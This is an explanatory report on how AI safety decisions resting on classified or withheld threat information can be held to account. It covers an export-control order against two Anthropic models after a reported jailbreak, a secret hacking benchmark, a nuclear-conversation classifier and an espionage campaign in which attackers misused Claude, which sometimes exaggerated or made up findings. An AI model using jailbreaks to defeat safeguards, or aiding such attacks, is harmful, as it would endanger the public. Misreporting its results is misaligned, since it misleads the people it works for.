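# Public accountability for AI safety decisions that rest on classified threat information

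## Classified threat information and what it means to answer for using it

A government classifies information by formally marking it as harmful to national security if disclosed, and only authorised people may then see it. Some of it is threat intelligence, which describes who might attack, how and with what tools. Governments use threat intelligence to make AI safety decisions, such as whether to restrict a model. Under US Executive Order 14409, for instance, a classified test sets the level of hacking ability at which an AI model becomes a "covered frontier model". AI companies also hold threat intelligence, and they act on it when they withdraw a feature or name an attacker. These decisions affect customers, rival firms and voters, who mostly cannot see the evidence for them. Public accountability here means that the people who decide must still answer to someone who can question them.

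### How information becomes classified

In the United States the president writes most of the secrecy rules. The Information Security Oversight Office publishes them as *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which Barack Obama signed. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has authority to classify, which belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and the people to whom they delegate it in writing.
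- The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, among them military plans, intelligence sources and methods, material from foreign governments, and the weak points of systems and infrastructure.
- The official judges that a leak could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

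The classification level depends on how much damage disclosure is expected to cause. "Confidential" means damage, "Secret" means serious damage and "Top Secret" means exceptionally grave damage. An official in significant doubt should choose the lower level or not classify the information at all. Classification normally ends within ten years, and within twenty-five at most, except for a few things, such as the identity of a human source, that can stay classified longer.

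Most classified documents draw on material that is already classified. Anyone who summarises or paraphrases such material must carry its markings into the new text, and needs no classifying authority to do so. If a memo about an AI model takes one sentence from a Secret report, that sentence is Secret in the memo too. The order also covers speech, because it applies to any knowledge that a person can communicate. An official who describes the report to a company over the telephone has passed on Secret information.

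### Clearance, need to know, and the protection of sources

A security clearance is a government's finding that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a given level. To read a particular file, the person must also have signed a non-disclosure agreement and have a "need to know", which means that someone in the executive branch has determined that they require the information for an authorised government task. A computer scientist with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no right to open a Top Secret file on an AI model until officials decide that her work requires it. This rule is awkward for anyone who hopes to check a government decision, because the branch that made the decision also decides who needs to see the evidence.

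When agencies refuse to disclose threat information, the usual reason is to protect sources and methods, the people and techniques they used to obtain it. *Unveiling Public Safety* (Pfaff and Ripley, 2024), a paper from the US intelligence agencies' own university, reports a warning from former officials that an adversary who reads a published fact can sometimes work out its source, and may then feed that source false information, or arrest or harm them. Foreign services and would-be informants who see this happen may stop sharing. Even facts that sound harmless can expose a source. If five people attended a meeting, a press release that reveals what they discussed gives their government five suspects.

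### Four kinds of hidden basis

Formal classification covers only part of the information that decision-makers withhold. AI decisions can rest on four kinds of withheld information, and a different party has the power to release each kind.

| Hidden basis | What keeps it hidden | Who may lawfully release it |
|---|---|---|
| Classified government intelligence | Executive order | The official who classified it, that official's successor or supervisor, or a delegated official; for sources and methods, also the Director of National Intelligence |
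| Nuclear information | The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | The Department of Energy, jointly with the Department of Defense for the military use of weapons |
| A company's own threat intelligence | The company's choice, its contracts and its duties to users | The company |
| Claims passed on by word of mouth | Whatever rule covers the underlying facts | Either side, if the facts are unclassified |

Classified intelligence is also subject to a public-interest test. In exceptional cases, a senior official may release information that still meets the standard for secrecy if the public interest outweighs the likely damage. The official has full discretion, and Executive Order 13526 gives nobody a right to challenge the decision in court. Releasing information can worry people as much as withholding it. In *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported a former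 official's warning that an administration figure with such freedom could expose hacking tools, strain foreign relationships and get people killed.

Unlike ordinary classified information, nuclear information can be secret before an official decides to classify it. The law's main category, Restricted Data, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly uranium and plutonium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits this definition is presumed secret until an Energy Department official rules on it. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can also determine in writing that work a private person did without a government contract is Restricted Data. The secrecy does not lapse with time,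 and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Protecting the Nation's Nuclear Information* (1995) explains that someone must review this material before its release. Under the U.S. Code, the president decides if the Energy and Defense departments disagree about releasing data on the military use of atomic weapons.

A company's own threat intelligence, such as its records of which accounts tried to misuse a model, falls outside the executive order unless the government owns or controls it. The company may publish it at any time, subject to its promises to users and business partners. But a government contractor that produces something it believes needs classification must protect the material and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

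An AI safeguard can involve both classified information and users' private conversations. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, began testing whether the AI company Anthropic's Claude models would reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The agency later wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share with Anthropic, which turned the list into a filter for suspicious conversations. Because the agency could not share everything it knew and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, they tested the filter on hundreds of artificial prompts. In testing, it caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms. In real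 use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. Outsiders can read these results but cannot judge whether the list of warning signs was a good one.

Evidence given only by word of mouth leaves the least to examine. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. Anthropic publicly repeated what it had heard and called the flaws the technique had uncovered minor. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out that the government had not published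 the order, the reason for it, or its legal basis. The public therefore had only Anthropic's description of the evidence, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the matter.

### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, or even a single journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition can be tested, and it is narrower than the word's common use as a loose term for good conduct.

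Transparency does not meet this definition, because publishing a document obliges nobody in particular to examine it. The consequences can also come from someone other than the forum. For example, an audit office usually cannot force an agency to change anything, but it exposes the waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

Secrecy can break the accountability relationship at any stage. An agency may refuse to confirm that a record exists, so the forum does not know there is anything to ask about. A forum that does gain access can question only what officials let it see. It may then be unable to publish the reasons for its judgement, so everyone else must trust the forum instead of the agency. The chain that Bovens describes from auditor to parliament to minister is especially fragile, because if the auditor may not pass on what went wrong, the people with the power to act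 do not learn that action is needed.

The classification system has its own forum. A person with authorised access who thinks a document is wrongly classified may challenge its status and appeal to a panel of officials from several departments. Members of the public can ask an agency to review a particular document and appeal to the same panel if it refuses. The panel can overrule an agency, whose head may then appeal to the president. This process meets Bovens's test for accountability, but it stays inside the executive branch, and the panel rules only on whether a document should remain secret, not on whether the government made a sound decision based on it.

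### The double black box

AI can add a second layer of obscurity. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, calls the result a "double black box" in an essay for Just Security. The outer box is national security secrecy, which is hard to check because congressional committees have thin staffs and limited expertise, and courts largely defer to the executive. The inner box is the AI system, because its users and even its programmers generally can't see how it reaches a recommendation. If an agency uses AI to pick out threatening activity in drone footage, overseers struggle to learn what the agency did, and its officials can't fully explain why the system flagged a particular scene. It also becomes harder to say who was at fault for a mistake.

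Deeks sees no single remedy. She proposes a statute on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the law that governs covert action, and regular reports to Congress. She also looks for checks from outsiders who have something the government needs, including foreign allies and technology companies. AI companies are an odd check, though, because they have commercial interests and secrets of their own.

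Her argument concerns agencies that use AI. When a secret decision is about an AI model, the inner box may be easier to get into, because anyone with access to the model can try the alleged attack. In June 2026 Anthropic compared the abilities shown in a report of the jailbreak with those of other public models and concluded that they were widely available. But the outer box stayed shut, and the company could say only that it believed this report was the basis of the order.

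### The case for secrecy and the case against too much of it

The first argument for secrecy is that officials can release a secret later but cannot take it back once it is out. A wrong release may harm an informant, or a hospital whose software still has the disclosed flaw. Pfaff and Ripley add that attackers can target vulnerabilities once they are public, and that readers may misunderstand intelligence out of context. The problem is particularly acute for jailbreaks, because a description detailed enough for the public to judge the danger may also be detailed enough for someone to copy.

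This is a strong argument for protecting information that would do harm if disclosed. It does not justify over-classification, which means marking information as secret when it doesn't need to be, or at a higher level than it needs. Pfaff and Ripley, who both work within the intelligence community, admit that officers classify things "just to be on the safe side", even emails inviting a colleague to lunch. Lauren Harper writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) that agencies reported 58,501 original decisions to classify in 2017, and 49 million derivative ones, where someone carried existing secrets into new material. There has been no government-wide count since, because the agencies' data were too poor to use.

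Harper's deeper complaint is that the executive branch both writes the rules and benefits from them. In 1997 a bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan urged Congress to set the rules for classification in statute, and Congress largely ignored it. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, prevent embarrassment, or restrain competition, but people without access cannot tell whether officials have obeyed. Some secrecy does not require classification. CBS News reported in *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* that in 2026 the Pentagon proposed a power to withhold "controlled unclassified information" from disclosure under those laws.

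One can accept both arguments, and agencies have sometimes acted as if they did. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, US agencies rapidly declassified detailed warnings while still protecting sources and methods, and Pfaff and Ripley credit this with helping companies prepare. So the need to protect a secret source does not by itself justify total silence. But in that case the government chose what to release and wanted people to believe it, which is much easier than releasing evidence that might show the government to be wrong.

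### Four questions and an invented case

Cleared advisers, inspectors general and courts that hear closed evidence (evidence that a judge sees and one of the parties does not) have little in common on the surface. Four questions make it possible to compare them:

1. Who chooses the checker?
2. What does the checker see?
3. What may the checker publish?
4. What follows when the checker finds fault?

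In an invented case, a company sells an AI model with a feature that scans a customer's network for security flaws. In a classified briefing, officials tell two cleared employees that a foreign group is using the feature to plan attacks on hospitals. The company finds a few suspicious accounts in its own logs and withdraws the feature the next day, citing "security reasons". Small security firms that relied on it complain, and the company asks a retired judge to review the decision.

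The company chose her, which may make the firms suspicious. But the government decides whether she gets a clearance and whether she needs to know what was in the briefing, so it can limit her review. The company can give her access to its logs at once. If officials then show her only a summary of their intelligence, she can check whether the company responded sensibly to what it was told, but not whether the information was true.

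Even if she does see everything, she will have signed a non-disclosure agreement and may be able to publish only that the withdrawal was "reasonable on the evidence". That statement gives the firms some assurance only if she was equally free to publish the opposite. If she finds that the officials confused the feature with a rival's product, the company can switch it back on, but nothing in her appointment obliges the agency to correct its report or explain the mistake to the firms that lost the tool.

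## How secret threat information leads to restrictions on AI models

In the invented case, the company withdrew one feature after one classified briefing. Real restrictions on AI models have been less straightforward. Some followed a government order or an official's request, and sometimes a company limited its own model without being asked. How much outsiders could check has depended mostly on the kind of secret involved.

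### The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to build a procedure for AI models with advanced hacking abilities.

| Step | Who decides | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies build a benchmark, a standard set of tests of hacking ability, and set a threshold | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, consulting others | That the benchmark exists, but not the tests or the threshold |
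| The government designates a model as a "covered frontier model" | The NSA director, after consulting other officials | Nothing, unless the government or the developer announces it |
| The developer gives the government early access for up to 30 days | The developer, who may refuse | Whatever either side announces |
| "Trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model before the public | The developer and the government together | Whatever either side announces; the order requires no list of names |

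The developer may know little more than the public does, because agencies share their assessments with it only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quoted Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, as saying that companies can decline the program but not the label.

The 30 days end when the model is released to the other trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, welcomed the shorter period because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

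There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Developers could tune their models to published tests, and a foreign intelligence service might learn from the choice of tests which attacks American agencies fear most. These are much weaker reasons for withholding a general description of the threshold. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the order with the European Union's AI Act. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but its powers are set out in a public statute. A company above or below the American threshold has no published criteria to cite if it disputes which side it is on.

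A clause in the order's section on frontier models says that nothing in "this section" authorises a compulsory licence or clearance for the release of AI models. An analysis in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created such a system anyway without a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned instead that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part. But the clause limits only that section, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already hold by law. These included the Commerce Department's power to control exports, which it used ten days after the order.

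### From a telephone call to a worldwide shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

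On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about its researchers' report of a jailbreak they had found in Fable 5. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Axios reported these calls in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The calls were not public at the time, and Amazon later said it does not share the details of such discussions.

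Accounts of 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. The exchanges took place by telephone, so outsiders have no document to check who said what.

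The order to cut off foreign nationals arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. The public could not see that anything had happened until then, when Anthropic announced the cutoff.

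### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, sends such a letter to tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a general rule would involve. The government does not normally publish the letter, so outsiders may never learn that a restriction exists unless the recipient speaks or someone leaks the text. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

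Someone did leak this one. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and lawyers could then examine its legal basis. Lutnick had relied on two powers:

- Under section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, Commerce may require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
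- Under section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it may place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Press reports differed on whether the letter contained reasons. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, while Reuters reported that he had acted because of the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Both descriptions are fair, because Lutnick named the legal category of risk but gave no facts to show that the models fell into it and did not say which military uses he had in mind.

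The legal theory was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, was not an export. Users of Fable 5 send questions and get answers but never receive the model itself. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought existing law did not cover it. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners from every country.

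According to the Harvard essay, Commerce might reply that access can amount to a transfer, because a rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train a copy on the answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggested that some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

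The leak let anyone check the letter against the statute and the old advisory opinions, but outsiders still could not check it against the evidence.

### The government's reasons

Anthropic wrote about the episode at length. The government said much less, so readers have to piece together its reasons from Lutnick's letters, a post by Sacks, anonymous briefings and a congressional hearing.

Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted much of the legal theory but accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of diversion a factual basis in the public record. That fear predated the jailbreak. Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* that officials had already considered export controls when Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, but held off because Anthropic revoked the access.

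Sacks's account centred on the jailbreak, which he said a highly credible partner of both sides had found. He wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the export control as a reluctant last resort. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported a senior official's complaint that the company had not taken the request seriously enough. Several sources told Fox that the government had presented the release as the first test of the new executive order. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given the company no details and that it had never refused to fix anything.

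There is a good argument for acting fast on a small finding. Only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5. An official who learns on a Thursday night that somebody has got past them cannot know by Friday how much further a skilled foreign team could go, and withdrawing the model later would not undo an attack. This argument also explains why the government left other companies alone, as an official told Axios that their models did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

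But the argument leaves two things unexplained. If the flaw was so serious, the company that had to fix it needed the details most, yet it says it received almost none. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is also a poor reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. To justify withdrawing Mythos 5, the government needed its other reason, the risk of diversion, and any intelligence behind that is still not public. Some observers suspected a third motive because the Pentagon had earlier labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. With so little public evidence, the government could not easily prove them wrong.

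### Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models

Once Anthropic had the report it believed the order was based on, it could give other models the same tasks instead of arguing over whether the government's fears were reasonable.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 identified software flaws in Amazon's report and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Several less capable models, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos unusual.

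This is strong evidence against the most alarming version of the claim, which Fox had reported from officials, that the workaround unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. If a much weaker model can do the same thing, the result does not demonstrate those abilities. The finding is weaker evidence about the safeguards as a whole, because one harmless jailbreak does not rule out a harmful one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic expected that someone would probably find a far broader jailbreak eventually.

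Anthropic's first statement also shows why a description of evidence is a poor substitute for the evidence. On 12 June the company wrote of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention the demonstration code, which it mentioned in its 30 June account. The code may not have changed the technical verdict, but a reader on 12 June would have wanted to know about it.

Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security. She told reporters that the government's response was out of proportion to the research, and *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) quotes her view that the model had shown "capabilities defenders need". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Moussouris came closest to being an independent checker in this case because she could publish a blunt opinion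 of the report, but Anthropic had chosen her and nobody had to act on her findings.

A sceptical reader still had to take some of this on trust. But anyone who had the report could repeat the comparison, because the other models were publicly available and it was clear whether a model had found the flaw. Amazon or the government could easily have exposed an error by Anthropic.

### How the controls ended

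Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The controls were then lifted in two stages.

On 26 June Lutnick released Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and let Anthropic's foreign employees use it again. He wrote that Commerce had evaluated the diversion risks and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned the next day.

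Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was not immediately clear what had changed officials' minds. The classifier may explain the change, or the government may have got promises it wanted. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments. That condition would make little sense if a faulty safeguard had been the only problem.

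On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked what facts and technical tests supported the military intelligence finding, which bodies took part, and whether other public models had the same ability. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary, so protecting secrets was no reason to leave the questions unanswered.

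In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, appeared before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny a call from Amazon's chief executive. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". He added that other departments had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged elsewhere in Commerce, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

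Kessler's answer appears to conflict with what Anthropic had written two weeks earlier. Anthropic said that researchers from the same centre had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The researchers may have reached this view only after the order, or the original decision may have been based on something other than the safeguards. Commerce could resolve much of this uncertainty, without revealing any attack techniques, by publishing the date and conclusion of the centre's first assessment.

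### GPT-5.6 and the power of a request

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that OpenAI released the model on 26 June to around 20 organisations without naming them.

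OpenAI told the public more about the model than the government did. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the strongest version was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, on one hacking benchmark while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, OpenAI's model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI judged the model below the "critical" level on its own scale of cyber risk. Readers could therefore get some idea of why officials were worried, and see that the company thought its safeguards were adequate. Neither OpenAI nor the government published the tests, if there were any, behind the government's request.

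OpenAI complied, but objected in its announcement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration approved a broad release.

A request is harder to examine than an order. The Commerce letter cited two laws, so lawyers could dispute its legal basis and a customer could sue. OpenAI's partners and would-be customers had no comparable document to challenge, because formally the company had made its own choice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the choice was not really free, since OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's models. The think tank opposes the administration on much else, but Kessler's testimony to the House committee supports its argument. He said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if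 they did not follow the path in the executive order. Axios's source, however, said OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before the action against Anthropic, though this does not rule out that the action later put pressure on the company. The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but has not published it, so other developers have to infer the rules from these two cases.

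### Claude Mythos Preview and the evidence for a company's own warning

The alarm over Mythos began when Anthropic restricted access to the model, which no government had asked it to do. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and, instead of selling it generally, gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) describes this as "differential access", meaning that defenders get a dangerous tool before attackers do.

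Outsiders had reason for doubt, because a company that declares its product too powerful to sell is also advertising it. Some observers dismissed the announcement as a publicity stunt. But Anthropic could not publish its best evidence, because it included details of flaws that nobody had yet repaired.

Two outside bodies partly settled the matter. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a "step up" over earlier models, with a significant improvement in simulated attacks that require many steps. Quinn pointed out that the testers could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

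In June, the research group Epoch AI took a different approach and gathered all the public evidence it could find. It distinguished between finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. The publicity had tended to merge the two. Epoch found a large and real jump in the model's ability to write exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It could not tell how much the model had improved the search for flaws in practice. Reports of new flaws had risen sharply under Project Glasswing, but so had spending on the search, and far more spending would turn up more flaws even with a model no better than the last one.

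So Epoch's review supported part of Anthropic's warning. Epoch didn't need to see the secret flaws, because different models can attempt the same published tests, which allows a fair comparison even when the most sensitive results stay hidden. Secrecy also becomes much less necessary once a software maker has repaired a flaw and its customers have installed the repair, and the finder can then publish the details for others to check.

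### The nuclear classifier and the limits of public testing

Anthropic's filter for dangerous nuclear conversations relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) list of warning signs, which is based on classified knowledge. When Anthropic announced the filter in August 2025, it said that nuclear information is so sensitive that a private company would find the risks hard to evaluate alone (Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2025).

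The filter was 96% accurate in preliminary testing. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, it sorted more than 300 artificial prompts into harmless and concerning, and the NNSA confirmed whether it had sorted them correctly. Because the NNSA both supplied the warning signs and checked the results, the 96% measures how closely the filter follows the agency's judgement. If the agency had left an important warning sign off its list, the filter could miss every conversation of that type and still score well.

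When the filter flags a harmless conversation, as it did with some about news from the Middle East, Anthropic's staff can read the conversation and see the mistake. But people without access to the classified information can't recognise a dangerous answer that the filter missed, because they would have to know which details matter for building a weapon, and the law keeps that knowledge secret.

The jailbreak claim of June 2026 was different because checking it did not require classified knowledge. An ordinary computer is enough to test whether a software flaw exists and whether an exploit works. Once Anthropic had Amazon's report, it could run the comparison in days. Officials had kept the evidence secret, but specialists without security clearances were competent to judge it without help from government experts.

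Someone who doubts the NNSA's list has no such test. A private physicist could not lawfully build a weapon to find out whether an answer would help, and a sufficiently good set of test questions might itself count as Restricted Data under the nuclear secrecy law. Waiting does not help either, because no repair would make a weapon design safe to publish. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that they could build similar filters with the NNSA. That would extend the protection to more models, but it would not provide an independent check on the list. If every company starts from the same agency's list, anything the list omits will be missing from all of their filters.

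## Naming attackers and arguing for policy from evidence that cannot be shown

Anyone who had Amazon's report could test the jailbreak on an ordinary computer. An attribution, which is a statement of who carried out an attack, is much harder to test. The evidence is usually in private logs and intelligence files, and whoever holds it has reasons not to release it. Governments and AI companies still publish attributions and use them to argue for sanctions, export controls and other policies.

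### How investigators work out who did it

Investigators start with what the attackers left behind, such as malicious code and login records. These usually lead to a computer or an account. The investigators then have to find out who was using it, then whether that person was working for a government. Each step relies more on inference than the one before.

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence described the main kinds of evidence in *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018). No single kind is normally enough to identify an attacker, and some are far more damaging to publish than others.

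| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead | Cost of publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical traces, such as malicious code | A match with earlier attacks | Groups share, steal and imitate code | Attackers rewrite the code |
| Infrastructure, such as servers and accounts | The same group using the same machines again | Many people can rent or hijack one server | Attackers move, and investigators lose sight of them |
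| Behaviour, such as working hours and methods | Habits typical of a known group | Attackers can fake habits, and many people share a time zone | Attackers change their habits |
| Motive | Who would want these targets | Several governments may want the same thing | Very little |
| Intelligence, such as intercepted messages or an informant | Who gave the orders | The source may be mistaken or lying | The agency may lose the source for good |

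Attackers sometimes plant false clues. In February 2018 hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with code that seemed to be North Korean. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky found that one of the clues was forged, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

Intelligence is often the most persuasive evidence and the most damaging to release. A government can discuss motive with little risk, but motive proves little. Its public case therefore tends to be weaker than its private one, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has strong secret evidence or none.

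### What "high confidence" means

American intelligence analysts use two separate scales, which their agencies' common rules set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Words such as "likely" express probability, and "likely" means 55 to 80%. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. For cyberattacks, the 2018 guide defines three levels:

- **High:** the evidence is beyond a reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative.
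- **Moderate:** the evidence is clear and convincing, and the case for any alternative is only circumstantial.
- **Low:** more than half of the evidence points one way, but there are significant gaps.

Even a high-confidence judgement can be wrong, and agencies can disagree about the same evidence. In January 2017 the CIA and FBI had high confidence that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, while the NSA had moderate confidence. Readers could learn something about the strength of the evidence from this difference without seeing the evidence itself.

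Companies have borrowed this vocabulary, but the directive does not bind them. When an AI company writes "high confidence", readers do not know what standard it applied, and there is no second agency to record a lower level of confidence.

### Anthropic's espionage report of November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it called GTG-1002 had misused Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The company had noticed the activity in mid-September, banned the accounts, and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

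The 13-page report describes in some detail how the attackers divided the work between people and AI, and acknowledges that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, which slowed the attackers down. But it gives no reasons for calling the group Chinese and state-sponsored. It also does not name the victims or include indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of attacking computers, that other organisations can look for in their own records.

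Murray (2025) explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that an organisation can infer that the same group attacked it only if it knows which tools or addresses to look for in its records. He contrasted Anthropic's report, which left out these indicators, with one on Chinese state hacking from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners, which listed them in detail. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic's report contained no actionable intelligence. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often people had stepped in and which tasks the AI had really sped up. Other experts thought the company had played down the human role, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

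Most of these critics asked what Claude had done and how defenders could use the report. Fewer questioned whether China was responsible, although the report contained the least evidence on that point.

In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave several reasons for attributing the campaign to Chinese state-sponsored hackers. The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and the targets fitted the aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not divulge. He also said that Anthropic had shared indicators of compromise with companies and research labs that had information-sharing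 agreements with it, but had not wanted to give them to the public.

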